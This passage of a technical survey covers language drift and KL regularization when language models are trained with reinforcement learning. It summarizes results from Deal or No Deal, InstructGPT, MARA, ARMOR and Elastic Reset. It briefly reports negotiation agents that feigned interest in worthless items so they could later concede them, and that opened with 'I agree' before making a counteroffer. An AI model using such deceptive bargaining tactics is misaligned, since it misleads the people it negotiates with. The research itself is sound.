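Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained agents to bargain in English. Two players see the same five to seven items (books, hats and balls) and have to divide them. Each player has private values for the items, and the whole set is worth 10 to each player. Some items are worth something to both players, so they cannot both get the maximum. They exchange messages until one signals a deal, and then each separately enters the agreed division. Both score zero if the entries differ or if they give up, which they may do after ten turns.

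Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 such dialogues between people and trained a network to imitate them. The resulting agent wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. They then used REINFORCE to train it to raise its own score over 4,086 simulated negotiations, with two safeguards against drift. The partner was a fixed copy of the supervised model, because updating both agents had led them away from human language. The agent also took one supervised update on human dialogues after every four reward updates. The supervised update had five times the learning rate of a reward update, so human text had more influence on training than its one-in-five share of the updates would suggest. Lewis and colleagues used both safeguards together, so their scores do not measure how much each contributed.

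They also tested a planning method called rollouts, in which the agent drafts ten possible messages, simulates five continuations of the conversation for each, and sends the message with the best expected score. In the table, the agent's score comes first, and a failed negotiation counts as zero unless the column is labeled otherwise.

| Agent | Against the supervised agent | Against people | Agent's score in completed deals with people | Deals completed with people |
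|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 6.2 | 76.5% |
| Reward-trained | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 6.4 | 67.3% |
| Supervised, with rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 7.1 | 72.1% |
| Reward-trained, with rollouts | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 8.0 | 57.2% |

Reward training helped a lot against the simulated partner used in training, but much less against people. Lewis and colleagues report that their reward-trained agents outperformed the supervised agent in negotiations with humans, but this is true only of completed deals. Over all negotiations, both reward-trained agents scored slightly below the supervised agent because people walked away more often. The agents had learned to repeat the same demand in different words, which worked on the simulated partner but not on people. A fixed partner cannot develop a private code with an agent, but the agent can still learn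 to exploit its weaknesses.

The model's English stayed mostly intact. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, rose from 5.47 to 5.86 on human messages, or about 0.07 nats per word. Lewis and colleagues point out that the rise may reflect a change in bargaining strategy rather than worse language. They also read the messages the agents had not copied from the human dialogues and found the overwhelming majority fluent.

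However, the agents did change how they used some phrases. The reward-trained agent with rollouts would open a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counteroffer, which frustrated its human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned that "I agree" makes an offer more likely to succeed, because in the human dialogues a message that begins this way usually comes near the end, and the partner rarely continues to bargain. Agents also feigned interest in items that were worthless to them so that they could later give them up as a concession, but this deception depends on the words keeping their ordinary meaning.

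In *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, Lowe and colleagues (2020) tracked performance as training alternated between supervised updates and self-play. In a game about images, most rounds of self-play lowered the agents' performance in the target language, and the supervised updates that followed raised it again. Freezing some of the parameters during self-play helped, possibly because it reduced the drift in each round. Otherwise, the differences between schedules were small.

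### One listener for several tasks

Lewis and colleagues had to keep the partner agent fixed because two agents that learn together can jointly change what their messages mean. Jacob and colleagues let both agents learn and used human data only at the start. To keep meanings stable, they paired one listener with several speakers, each with a different task.

Their proof for the button game shows why this can work. Suppose one speaker needs the listener to press red for the triangle, and a second needs it to press blue. Both start out saying "push red" for the triangle equally often. At first, their effects on the listener cancel out exactly, so it doesn't change. But the listener leans toward English, and as the speakers adapt to it, the first says "push red" more often and the second says "push blue" more often. From then on, both reward the listener for taking the words in their English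 sense.

Jacob and colleagues tested the idea in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which players build an army and try to destroy the opponent's base. The speaker chooses an instruction, such as "attack with dragon", and the listener moves the units. Both started with supervised training on 76,045 human instructions and the moves that followed them, then trained only to win. The speaker could choose only among the 500 most common human instructions, so its grammar could not drift, but the listener could still learn to attach different meanings to them. For the multitask version, the researchers used three sets of rules that differed in how strong the units were against each other. They trained a separate speaker for each set and a single listener for all three.

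The researchers measured drift by telling the listener to build a particular unit and recording what it built. The probability of building the wrong unit, summed over unit types, was 2.98 for the listener trained on one task and 1.98 for the multitask listener. The meaning of "swordman" shifted most. Spearmen are slightly stronger in the original game, so a listener that builds a spearman when told to build a swordman wins more often. Rules that make other units stronger weaken this incentive.

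Jacob and colleagues also paired each listener with a speaker trained only on human data. The single-task listener won 48.4% of these games and the multitask listener won 60.7%. Part of this gap comes from practice, because the multitask listener had played three times as many games, split equally among three sets of rules. With the same total number of games, the single-task listener won 59.2%. In similar comparisons under three other sets of rules, the multitask listener was ahead by about 2 to 4 points. Training on several tasks therefore reduced drift in MiniRTS but did not eliminate it, although it does in the proof.

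### Pretraining text in InstructGPT

The best-known use of a weighted sum is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, combined it with a KL penalty:

J = E[ r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) ] + α · E[ ln π(z) ]

Here x is a user's prompt, y the model's response, ρ the anchor from supervised training, and z a passage from GPT-3's pretraining text. They set β to 0.02 and α to 27.8, and used eight pretraining passages for each response. This doubled the training time. With four passages per response, the model often became steadily worse at predicting ordinary text.

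The extra term repaired skills that training from human feedback had damaged. The table gives the largest model's scores when the prompt included a few worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | Human feedback, no pretraining text | Human feedback with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2, F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP, F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
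| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag, accuracy) | 79.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |

Mixing pretraining text into reinforcement learning recovered less of the lost performance when the prompt contained no worked examples. On DROP without such examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5, while the reinforcement learning model scored 13.1 without the pretraining text and 15.2 with it. A model fine-tuned only on human demonstrations scored 15.8, so reward training probably accounts for little of the loss. Human evaluators liked responses from the versions with and without pretraining text about equally.

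A stronger KL penalty could not replace the pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, measuring the penalty against the original GPT-3. Even at β = 2, a hundred times the usual value, the model did not recover its scores on the reading tests SQuADv2 and DROP, and its reward fell sharply. A pretraining weight of 20 or more restored the scores, probably because the two terms act on different text. The penalty compares the models only on responses to users' prompts, few of which resemble a reading test, while pretraining text covers a far wider range. The penalty was still necessary, because people gave low ratings to models trained with the pretraining text and β = 0.

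Training on human text also brings back the faults in that text. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the smallest GPT-3 model gave true answers 31% of the time. Training with human feedback raised this to 55%, but adding the pretraining text lowered it to 30%. In the largest model, the same addition lowered the rate only from 76% to 71%.

### Supervised examples in the training of reasoning models

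In 2025, several groups mixed supervised examples into the training of models that reason toward a checkable answer, mainly to teach the models something new. If every answer that a model samples is wrong, all of them earn the same reward, r − r̄ is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A worked solution still provides a gradient. *SuperRL* (2025) therefore chooses between a reward update and a supervised update for each problem, depending on the rewards the model obtains. *SRFT* (2025) applies both losses in a single stage and weights them according to the policy's entropy.

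Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, add supervised training only on problems that are hard for the model. They report better reasoning scores than the previous best method, with 1.5% as much supervised data and 20.4% as much reinforcement learning data. In their setting, supervised updates erase skills that the model learned from reward, which is the opposite of language drift. To limit this forgetting, they compute the supervised loss only on words where the model's predictions are uncertain, and freeze the parameters that matter most for the reward-trained skills.

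A plain weighted sum of the two objectives can also fail to improve the reward, and sometimes lowers it, according to *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025). This is unsurprising, because the supervised part of the gradient pushes the model away from the words that earn high reward whenever people use different ones.

### The mixing weight and the reach of the corpus

In the French-to-English-to-German translation game, Lu and colleagues found that a low weight α on the supervised loss gave better German, which is the task, while a high α gave better English. With α at 1 or 5, the drift stopped and the English score was 1.2 BLEU points higher than with another method they proposed, but the agents did worse at the task. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* reports that training on both losses also sometimes collapses after a long period of apparent success.

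However high its weight, the supervised loss acts only in contexts that occur in the human text. A neural network shares its parameters across contexts, so the protection may carry over to similar ones, but this is not guaranteed. Rare words are less protected even when the corpus contains them, because the supervised gradient corrects a word only when it appears in the human data, while the reward can change it every time the agent uses it. Lu and colleagues still saw drift on rare words with methods that otherwise kept the English intact.

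Drift can also lead an agent to start a sentence in a way that no person would. The supervised corpus then has no example of how to continue it. A KL penalty still applies, because it is computed on the messages that the agent writes.

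## Forward and reverse KL compared

Supervised training and the KL penalty both keep an agent near human language, but they use KL divergence in opposite directions. The penalty uses reverse KL, KL(π, ρ), which averages ln(π/ρ) over messages sampled from the policy π. Forward KL, KL(ρ, π), averages ln(ρ/π) over messages sampled from the pretrained model ρ.

Suppose the anchor generates two ordinary phrasings of a question equally often and a clipped phrasing occasionally. During training, one speaker almost stops using one of the ordinary phrasings. Another keeps both but uses the clipped phrasing ten times as often as the anchor.

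| | "is it a cat?" | "is that a cat?" | "is cat?" | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Speaker that drops a phrasing | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 1.57 |
| Speaker that adds odd phrasing | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The dropped phrasing produces a larger divergence than the odd phrasing in both directions, ten times as large under forward KL but only twice as large under reverse KL.

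Reverse KL weights each phrasing by how often the speaker still uses it, so a phrasing the speaker has nearly dropped counts for little. Here "is that a cat?" contributes 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.49), or −0.04 nats, and the divergence comes from the overuse of "is it a cat?". If "is that a cat?" vanishes and "is it a cat?" takes over its share, reverse KL rises only to 0.68 nats, while forward KL becomes infinite. In general, a policy that discards a share q of the anchor's output and keeps the rest in the same proportions has a reverse KL of −ln(1 − q). The 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for cheerful continuations would let a policy discard all but 1/22,000 of what the anchor writes.

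Forward KL has the opposite weakness, since it barely penalizes a speaker for using phrases the anchor almost never uses. If the anchor used "is cat?" once in a million questions, a speaker that used it a fifth of the time would have a reverse KL of 2.26 nats but a forward KL of 0.22. Reverse KL is therefore better at preventing broken English, while forward KL is better at preventing a loss of variety.

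### The samples each direction needs

Supervised training minimizes the forward KL from human language to the policy, because its loss differs from that divergence only by a constant. Lambert also derives this. The training requires human sentences but not their probabilities.

The reverse KL penalty in RLHF requires a frozen model that can score whatever the policy writes, but it requires no human sentences during training. Developers can also use forward KL by sampling messages from the frozen model and training the policy on them.

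### Mode-seeking and mass-covering

Textbooks call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering", where a mode is a peak in a distribution. The standard illustration fits a single bell curve to data with two equal peaks, say at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. Minimizing reverse KL places the curve over only one peak, leaving a divergence of about ln 2. Minimizing forward KL gives a wide curve centered on 0, where there is almost no data.

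GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this contrast arises because a bell curve cannot have two peaks. Language models are far more flexible than bell curves, and a model flexible enough to match the data reaches zero divergence at the same distribution in either direction.

A reward also moves the target away from the anchor. Under a reverse KL penalty, the best policy is π\*, the anchor multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled. GX-Chen and colleagues derive its counterpart for a forward penalty. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one message to another must leave the objective unchanged, so r(y) + β · ρ(y)/π(y) equals the same number Λ for every message. This gives

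π(y) = β · ρ(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ lies far enough above the highest reward for the probabilities to add up to one.

Suppose "is it a cat?" gets a reward of 1, "is that a cat?" gets 0.9 and "is cat?" gets 0. The table shows the share of questions that the best policy still phrases as "is that a cat?".

| β | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
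| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.005 |

When the penalty is strong, forward and reverse KL give similar results. As β falls, the share of answers with the slightly worse phrasing shrinks exponentially under reverse KL but only in proportion to β under forward KL. But even under forward KL, that phrasing appears in only one answer in 200 at β = 0.001, a value GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common. They conclude that collapse is often the correct solution of the objective, and that variety depends mainly on β, the rewards and the anchor. They also prove that training with a forward KL penalty does not, in general, follow the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target, so forward KL's "mass-covering" label does not apply to such training.

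If two messages earn the same reward, both formulas preserve the anchor's odds between them. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as another cause of collapse, because a correct answer that is rare under the anchor stays rare relative to common correct answers, whatever β is. But for an agent that should keep speaking English, the purpose of the penalty is to preserve those odds.

### Rescaling the reward

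GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy that leaves the penalty alone and changes the reward. They call it Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). From the answers in a batch that score above a threshold, it selects the one with the highest probability under the anchor, z. Every answer y above the threshold then receives the reward

r̄(y) = r(z) + β · ( ln ρ(z) − ln ρ(y) )

Good answers that are rarer under the anchor get a larger bonus. Substituting r̄ into the formula for π\* gives ρ(y) · e^(r̄(y)/β) = ρ(z) · e^(r(z)/β). This value is the same for every good answer, so the best policy gives them all equal probability.

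The first test of MARA used a task with two correct answers, in which Qwen2.5-3B had to output either 1 or 2. With the ordinary penalty, all runs but one collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which was more likely under the base model. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often, with no loss in correctness.

Qwen3-1.7B was then trained on chat prompts and tested on creative questions. A second reward model, not used in training, scored the quality of its answers. RLOO, like GRPO, is a policy-gradient algorithm.

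| Training | Score from the second reward model | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the score and 0.25 for the number of distinct kinds, so the reverse version's advantage is uncertain. Neither version recovered the base model's semantic diversity. In a drug-design task, MARA found 4% more high-scoring molecules than the standard algorithm, but they fell into fewer structurally different groups (59 against 67).

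MARA suits mathematics or chemistry, where a rare correct answer is as good as a common one, but it would be a poor defense against language drift. If "is cat?" gets the right reaction from the listener and so passes the threshold, MARA makes it as probable as "is it a cat?". The anchor assigns a higher probability to normal English, but this difference cancels out of the formula for every message that succeeds at the task.

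The shape of the optimum also cannot fully explain the collapse in the task with two answers. Since 1 and 2 earn the same reward, the best policy under the ordinary penalty keeps the base model's odds between them. It would almost always output 1 only if the base model already did. Part of the collapse probably happens during training, before the policy reaches the optimum. Reward training reinforces an answer each time the policy samples it, so the more common of two correct answers gains probability faster.

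### Choosing the target and the divergence separately

Distribution matching involves specifying a target distribution and choosing a divergence to minimize between it and the model. In *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) compare this approach with reward maximization. They prove that training with a KL penalty is a special case of distribution matching, in which the target is π\* and the divergence is reverse KL. An explicit target can also express requirements on the output as a whole, such as that half the texts mention women. A reward for individual texts can't express this requirement, because it concerns a proportion across many texts.

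Minimizing forward KL to such a target p normally requires samples from p, which are hard to obtain. The Distributional Policy Gradients (DPG) algorithm instead samples from the policy and weights each message by p(y)/π(y). The resulting gradient estimate is correct on average but noisy. If the target is the anchor from the cat example and the speaker asks "is that a cat?" only 1% of the time, each of those rare samples gets a weight of 49. Korbak and colleagues reduced the noise by subtracting a constant from the weights, as REINFORCE subtracts the average reward. This made training more stable and helped the models meet the constraints more closely.

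*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to f-divergences, a family that includes both directions of KL. Each f-divergence is the average of f(π(y)/p(y)) over samples from the target p, for some convex function f with f(1) = 0. Its gradient has the form of an ordinary policy gradient with −f′(π(y)/p(y)) in place of the reward. The table gives this quantity for the two speakers in the cat example, shifted so that it is zero for a message the speaker uses as often as the target does. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two.

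| Divergence | Dropped phrasing (p/π = 49) | Overused phrasing (p/π = 0.1) | Message the target never uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 48 | −0.9 | −1 |
| Reverse KL | 3.89 | −2.30 | −∞ |
| Jensen–Shannon | 3.22 | −0.60 | −0.69 |

Forward KL very strongly rewards recovering a lost phrasing, but its penalty for nonsense never exceeds 1. Reverse KL's penalty for nonsense has no upper limit. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids extreme values for both lost phrasings and nonsense, which probably makes it easier to train with.

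Go and colleagues compared four divergences as training objectives on 13 tasks, such as reducing gender bias and writing code that compiles. None was best on every task. Training with Jensen–Shannon divergence often balanced meeting the constraint and keeping variety well, and it frequently gave better results than training with forward KL, even when they measured the results by forward KL. The differences persisted as they increased the model's size from 127 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

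### Keeping variety in reasoning models

In RLVR, researchers track variety with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Training often raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k for large k, because the model repeats one approach. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports this decline both with a reverse KL penalty and with no penalty. The reverse penalty did even worse on problems outside the training domain. The model kept several solution styles with forward KL, but only one with reverse KL. Forward KL works like an anchor dataset on which the model keeps practicing what it could already do.

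In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) varied the divergence continuously from forward KL (α = 0) to reverse KL (α = 1). This α is unrelated to the mixing weight for supervised training. Their target is the base model with all incorrect answers removed and the odds between correct ones unchanged. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write computer-checkable proofs in the language Lean and tested it on 200 unseen theorems. GRPO solved many more theorems than the base model on the first attempt but fewer once each had about 16 attempts. At α = 0.25, the model beat the base model at pass@1 and had the best pass@256 of all the methods. At α = 0.999, it roughly matched GRPO's precision and covered more theorems. The method needed a cap on the weights to remain stable at low α, and the evidence comes from one model and one kind of task.

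Kruszewski and colleagues disagree with GX-Chen and colleagues about the cause of collapse. They consider the target sound and blame the divergence used to approximate it with a limited model. The Lean results partly support them, because a model that matched their target on every theorem would prove every theorem the base model can, so a loss of coverage means that training missed the target. But GRPO with a strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) also preserved most of the base model's coverage, which fits GX-Chen and colleagues' emphasis on β.

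Later work also suggests that the direction of the KL penalty is only part of the problem. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues from an idealized model of training that neither direction prevents collapse, since a large enough reward overcomes forward KL too. According to *SAGE* (2026), removing the reverse KL penalty or replacing it with a forward one can improve pass@k but often destabilizes training or lowers pass@1.

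The choice of reference model can matter more than the direction of the KL penalty. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), a KL penalty with β = 0.3 kept diversity at 0.93 on a planning task called PantryPlan, compared with 0.91 for the initial policy. Pass@8 was 0.83, slightly above the 0.80 of a rival method that trains on stored correct solutions. On a second task, MathIR, the same β left diversity at only 0.10 and reduced pass@8 to 0.21, compared with 0.82 for the rival method.

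### Adding samples from the anchor

Huang, Wu and colleagues (*ARMOR*, 2026) measured both directions of KL while varying the penalty weight β. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics until just before its score on the AIME 2024 competition problems began to fall, although its training reward was still rising. They made this best version the anchor and continued training with β at 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1. With β at 0.1 or below, the penalty only delayed the decline. With β at 1, the score neither fell nor improved.

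After 100 further steps, a higher β had reduced reverse KL drastically but forward KL much less. According to Huang and colleagues, this is because reverse KL penalizes the policy for giving answers that are improbable under the anchor but not for omitting answers the anchor would give, so the policy can settle on a few shortcuts that the anchor also uses.

This explanation is probably incomplete. The main experiments put the k3 estimator in the loss, and Tang and Munos showed that its average gradient is that of forward KL. The AIME scores behaved the same way with k2, whose gradient is that of reverse KL. Both estimators use only answers sampled from the policy. If the policy produces a type of solution once in 100,000 attempts, most batches contain no example of it, and neither estimator can restore it.

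ARMOR supplies the missing examples. For each problem, the policy generates 15 answers and the anchor adds one correct answer, which takes about 25% more sampling. ARMOR uses no KL penalty. The update treats all 16 answers as samples from a mixture of the two models, with most of the weight on the policy. PPO and related algorithms limit how much one update can change a word's probability, and the mixture relaxes this limit for words to which the anchor assigns high probability. The table compares the best versions before and after ARMOR with two training algorithms, DAPO and QAE. GPQA is a test of graduate-level science.

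| Model and algorithm | Math average | Math pass@16 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 40.6 → 45.8 | 60.5 → 62.3 | 38.3 → 42.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | 45.6 → 54.3 | 70.6 → 72.2 | 49.9 → 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, QAE | 43.1 → 44.8 | 56.8 → 56.8 | 40.8 → 39.0 |

Huang and colleagues chose each version by its AIME 2024 score, which is part of the math average, so the averages are somewhat inflated. Scores also rose on AIME 2025, from 15.2 to 18.1 for the smaller model with DAPO. The anchor samples alone prevented the decline, but scores peaked lower than when the blended update was also used. With the blended update alone, scores peaked higher than with DAPO and then collapsed. QAE gained least, possibly because it ignores about 80% of the answers in a batch, including some from the anchor.

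### Divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Forward KL covers only the distribution that supplies the samples. In supervised training, that distribution is the new training set rather than the model's earlier behavior, so covering it need not preserve old skills. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either supervised examples or GRPO without a KL penalty, and then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. At equal performance on the new task, the supervised models had forgotten much more than the GRPO models.

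To look for a cause, they trained a small network to sort images of digits into even and odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, so many different policies could score perfectly. The network had also learned to classify clothing, and they measured how much of that ability it lost. Forward KL, or KL(base model, trained model), computed on the digits alone, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. Reverse KL explained 93%, and measures of how much the network's weights changed explained 34% to 58%. For the language models, forward KL explained 71%.

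Shenfeld and colleagues then calculated the set of perfect labels closest to the base model's predictions. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so how far the model moved from the base model mattered more than the algorithm. Reinforcement learning usually moves the model less because it trains on answers the model already gives. Training only on the model's own correct answers worked about as well as GRPO, so learning from wrong answers was not the reason for the smaller shift.

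*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that GRPO changes the model less and causes less forgetting than supervised training, but it found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting. Across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between forward KL and forgetting was 0.52, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove, under idealized conditions, that reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the perfect policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting model. An agent trained this way would have some protection against drift even without a KL penalty, as long as English earns the full reward. But the proof assumes the reward for each answer stays fixed. In a game where the listener is also learning, the reward for a sentence changes whenever the listener starts to interpret it differently, and the nearest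 perfect policy can move away from English.

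## Fixed, moving and reset anchors

The anchor in a KL penalty can change during training. Some developers use a slowly updated average of the policy, and others replace the frozen copy with the current policy at intervals. A moving anchor gives the policy more room to learn, but over a long run both can drift away from English.

### Total distance and speed

A fixed anchor limits how far the policy can end up from the pretrained model. Suppose training finds a policy π that does at least as well on the penalized objective as the anchor ρ. The anchor pays no penalty, so

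β · KL(π, ρ) ≤ (average reward of π) − (average reward of ρ)

With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, such a policy is at most 10 nats from the anchor, however long training lasts.

A moving anchor is typically an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's parameters. Let θ be the parameters of the policy and θ̄ those of the anchor. After each update,

θ̄ ← η · θ̄ + (1 − η) · θ

where η is slightly below 1. At η = 0.99, the anchor is roughly an average of the last 100 versions of the policy.

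Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, derive how a policy and such an anchor move together. In a version of their equations with a single parameter, the reward pushes the policy by a constant amount g at each update, and the penalty pulls it back in proportion to its lead over the anchor:

θ ← θ + g − c · (θ − θ̄)

where c grows with β. The lead settles at g / (1 − η + c). From then on, policy and anchor travel together at a speed of g · (1 − η) / (1 − η + c) per update. A fixed anchor corresponds to η = 1, which makes this speed zero. The table shows the policy's distance from its starting point for g = 1, c = 0.09 and η = 0.99.

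| Updates | No penalty | Fixed anchor | Moving average | Anchor replaced every 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 11 | 19 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 11 | 109 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 11 | 1,009 | 111 |

The moving-average anchor slows the policy to a tenth of its unpenalized speed but never stops it. Real rewards rarely push a policy in one direction forever, so these distances are a worst case.

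*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives the optimal policy for an anchor that is replaced at intervals. If each stage of training reaches its optimum before the next begins, the policy after k stages is the original anchor multiplied by e^(k·r/β) and normalized. A fixed anchor with a penalty of β/k has the same optimum. In the earlier example with three messages, the highest-reward message makes up 34% of the agent's output after one stage at β = 1 and 98% after five.

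### A moving average in the translation game

Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2022), in *Countering Language Drift with KL Regularization*, tested a moving anchor in the French-to-English-to-German game. They treated drift as a problem of noisy optimization, which a slowly changing target might steady. At each word of the English sentence the current speaker wrote, a KL term with a weight of 2 penalized differences between its probabilities for every possible next word and those of its own moving average. Every method started from the same pretrained networks and ran for 40,000 steps with five random seeds.

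In the simplest comparison, the researchers froze the speaker and trained only the listener. In another, they added a likelihood bonus from a text-only model of English, and in a third, they continued supervised training on the translated TED talks (multi-task training). They also tried Lu and colleagues' seeded iterated learning, which alternates between playing the game and training "student" copies on the output of the agents that played it.

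| Method | English BLEU | German BLEU | Sum of the two changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 32.6 | 18.0 | |
| Frozen speaker | 32.6 | 25.1 | +7.1 |
| REINFORCE alone | 30.0 | 30.3 | +9.7 |
| Likelihood bonus | 31.5 | 30.2 | +11.1 |
| Multi-task training | 32.9 | 28.5 | +10.8 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 27.7 | 24.3 | +1.4 |
| KL to the moving average | 32.6 | 29.8 | +11.8 |

With the moving average, the speaker's English score ended where it began, and the German score was within half a point of the best. Larger Transformer networks gave a similar ranking. The experiment tests the likelihood bonus and multi-task training at only one weight each, and a different weight would have traded one score against the other. It also has no penalty toward a fixed copy of the speaker. It therefore shows that a moving anchor can work, but not that it works better than a fixed one of the same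 kind.

More surprisingly, the baseline, REINFORCE alone, lost only 2.6 points of English, while Lee and colleagues had reported a loss of nearly 15. Noukhovitch and colleagues found three differences in the code: the method of estimating the average reward, the lack of a cap on gradient size, and the order of two text-preparation steps. They thought the length of training was a more likely cause. In the earlier experiments, the German score had leveled off while the English score kept falling, so the extra updates added drift without improving performance on the task. Noukhovitch and colleagues instead chose learning rates so that each method's combined score peaked at around 40,000 steps.

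Their speaker also started out better at French-to-English translation, scoring 38.5 BLEU on TED talks against 34.1 for Lee and colleagues' speaker, which may have helped. They also calculated BLEU differently, so the scores are not strictly comparable. In a later experiment by the same group, with Transformers and 50,000 updates, REINFORCE alone lost 6.6 points. The severity of drift in this game depends on the setup.

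The results of seeded iterated learning failed to reproduce, despite months of work with its inventors. Its central claim is that a student can outperform the teacher it learns from, but in these experiments the student never did.

### Drift in the listener

The English score measures only the speaker. Noukhovitch and colleagues point out that in many applications people would use the listener instead, such as in a system that books flights from typed requests. They therefore gave the trained listener correct English captions and scored its German. The methods generally caused no drift on this measure, so learning the speaker's altered English had not made the listener forget ordinary English. The listener trained with REINFORCE alone did as well as the one trained with the moving average, and both did better than the listener paired with a frozen speaker.

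This was a mild test because the speaker's English had changed little and the listener trained on correct German captions throughout, which tied its output to the true meaning of each sentence. By contrast, the listener in the strategy game MiniRTS trained only to win, and it drifted.

### Elastic Reset

Instead of moving the anchor toward the policy, a developer can move the policy back. Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, keep a moving average of the policy during training. Every n updates, they replace the policy with this average, then restart the average from the pretrained model:

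θ ← θ̄, then θ̄ ← θ₀

where θ₀ stands for the pretrained parameters. The value function, a network that predicts how much reward a partial text will earn, keeps what it has learned. The retrained policy therefore gets more accurate guidance than it did the first time. Training can still include a KL penalty toward the pretrained model, usually a weak one.

Final scores are a poor way to compare such methods, because researchers stop training at an arbitrary point, usually before drift becomes severe. Noukhovitch and colleagues instead plot the least drift that each method achieved at each level of reward. A method is better if its curve shows less drift at every reward it reaches.

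By this standard, Elastic Reset beat all the other methods in the translation game. The table gives the scores after 50,000 updates with two resets.

| Method | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 36.2 | 23.8 |
| REINFORCE alone | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| KL penalty toward a text-only model | 30.8 | 33.2 |
| Multi-task training | 35.2 | 32.2 |
| Elastic Reset | 36.3 | 32.9 |

After the first reset, the German score dipped and recovered within 5,000 updates, while the English score jumped and did not fall back to its earlier low.

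In the second task, GPT-2 completed film reviews, and a classifier rewarded positive ones. The measure of drift was the model's perplexity on real reviews, which was 32.45 before training. PPO with a KL penalty reached a reward of 0.596 and a perplexity of 33.45, while Elastic Reset reached 0.611 and 33.32. Those gaps are within the margin of error, but the curves showed a clearer advantage for Elastic Reset. Without any KL penalty, Elastic Reset still did about as well as PPO with its best penalty.

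The third task was to train LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, to answer technical questions from the website StackExchange. The reward model was trained on users' votes. Both methods used a KL penalty with β = 0.02.

| Measure | Before reward training | PPO | Elastic Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in reward | 0 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Perplexity on StackExchange text | 4.43 | 4.62 | 4.57 |
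| Programming problems solved on the first attempt | 11.0% | 7.8% | 11.0% |
| Programming problems solved within ten attempts | 12.7% | 10.7% | 13.0% |

PPO lowered the model's first-attempt score on programming problems by almost a third, while Elastic Reset did not lower it. The two methods differed much less in perplexity.

It is unclear how much the second step of the reset, restarting the average, contributes. With η = 0.99 and 23,000 updates between resets, the pretrained model's weight in the average shrinks to about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so restarting the average from that model should make no difference. It made almost none in the translation game, where resetting to an average that never restarted gave the same English score and a German score within 0.1. On film reviews, restarting the average did reduce drift at high rewards, which the formula doesn't explain. Noukhovitch and colleagues concede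 that the method is sensitive to the timing of resets, which they chose by judging when the model seemed to be overfitting.

### Replacing the anchor in long runs

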